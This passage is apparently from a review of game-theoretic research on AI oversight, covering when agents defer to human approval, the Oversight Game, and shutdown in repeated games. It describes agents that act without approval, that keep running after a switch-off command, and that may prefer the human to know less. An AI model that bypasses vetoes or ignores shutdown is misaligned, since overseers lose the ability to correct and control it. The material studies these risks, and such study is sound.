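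In their example, a human wants to delete some files, and the agent has obtained code to do it. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code is either legacy or modern, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
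|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so the human vetoes it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the human approves it. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average.

The agent and the human can do better if the agent runs legacy code immediately and waits for approval only when the code is modern. The human knows this policy and can infer that any request concerns modern code, but still vetoes on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The only change is that legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it gains 3, so the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

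So an agent can have a reason to bypass even a human who never makes a mistake. Bypassing helps because, if the agent always waited, a human on version 1.0 would veto useful legacy code along with harmful modern code. The agent isn't more reliable than the human here, since acting every time would be worth only 0.5.

The agent loses nothing by waiting if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows. Both results hold even if neither of them knows the full situation. In the original game, the human also knows their own preferences, so the agent can always wait.

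Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions and two types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the pair does best when the agent always waits. The human approves on version 2.0 and vetoes otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the full number, the agent should run code A immediately and wait only with code B. The human then vetoes code B on version 1.0, the one case that loses 5, and approves it on the other two versions. The average rises to 4/3. If the agent still always waited, the average would rise only to 7/6, because the human would not know which type of code they were approving.

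A designer therefore can't rely on giving the human more information to make the agent wait more. Taking information away from the agent can also make it wait less. Letting the two exchange messages never lowers the best payoff they can achieve, but it too can reduce waiting. In one family of examples, allowing the agent a single extra message changed its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

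Full communication avoids the conflict. If the agent in the first example could tell the human which type of code it had, it could always wait and average (3 + 5)/4 = 2, better than the 7/4 it gets by sometimes acting alone. Nayebi's agent, which always waits, would get only 1 without communicating but could get 2 by reporting the type of code. Reporting one fact about a piece of code is practical, but communication is much harder when the agent's decision rests on thousands of observations.

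In both file-deletion examples, the human would give the same replies even without inferring anything from the agent's decision to wait. Garber and colleagues also study humans who don't make this inference, which they think is more realistic. Giving such a human more information can still make the agent wait less, and can even lower their shared payoff. An agent that maximises that payoff may then prefer the human to know less.

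Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that bypasses the human can be a concern even if it does so only when this raises the human's payoff, because the payoff in the model may not include everything the human cares about. If it doesn't, the 7/4 may overstate what the human gains, and a designer might reasonably accept an average payoff of 1 in return for a veto over every action.

### Repeated decisions and costly approval

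The games above assume a single round and no penalty for seeking approval. Freedman and Gleave show that an agent may stop obeying shutdown commands if either assumption changes.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent can propose either of two actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to switch off. The agent concludes that the first action is harmful, but the second might still be useful, and it has 99 rounds left. So instead of switching off, it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the second action. The problem disappears if the human has a third reply, "wait", for rejecting a proposal without ending the game. A rational human who still says "switch off" must then think that neither action is worthwhile, so the agent has nothing to gain by staying on.

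People are also more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single step, which gives the agent more reason to ignore their judgment. The agent could ask about one small step at a time, but it would have to ask far more often. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless.

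If each request subtracts *c* points, the agent in the first example should wait only if 10(1 − *p* − *e*) is more than *c*. When *c* is 1, it should act alone once it is more than 90% sure, even if the human never errs. Benavoli and colleagues find that an agent with no uncertainty never defers when communication carries a penalty, even to a perfectly rational human.

Freedman and Gleave point out that the disobedient agents in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and rarely carry out the action the human has just vetoed. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated. Calibration is the weak point, because Carey's faulty agent confidently carries out the harmful action.

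Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study repeated decisions in which asking carries a penalty and the human's attention is limited. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or check. The human can correct an action only if the agent asks and the human checks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the two players' rewards, if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the change can't harm the human. The main condition is that whenever one player changes strategy, a single shared quantity changes by exactly as much as that player's reward. Another is that asking is a burden for the agent.

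They tested the idea in a grid world where an agent's fixed policy led it through lava. The simulated human didn't know the goal, and when asked, it chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava. After training, the agent asked for help near the lava, acted alone elsewhere, and reached the goal without entering the lava. The human therefore only needs to be better than the agent at avoiding the particular mistake, not at the task as a whole. In a second test, two 30-billion-parameter language models learned to act as agent and overseer on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and safety violations fell.

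The designer has to set the rewards so that the conditions of the proof hold. An error in those rewards could make an agent act when it should ask, and the human in this game couldn't then step in. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model situations in which people can't force the agent to stop and have to rely on its willingness to ask.

Their game also assumes that both sides know the rewards and the situation. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry (2026)*, only the human knows what they want, and only the agent knows how good its proposals are likely to be. The human therefore can't decide how closely to check the agent from their own preferences alone, because the right amount of checking also depends on how good the proposals are likely to be.
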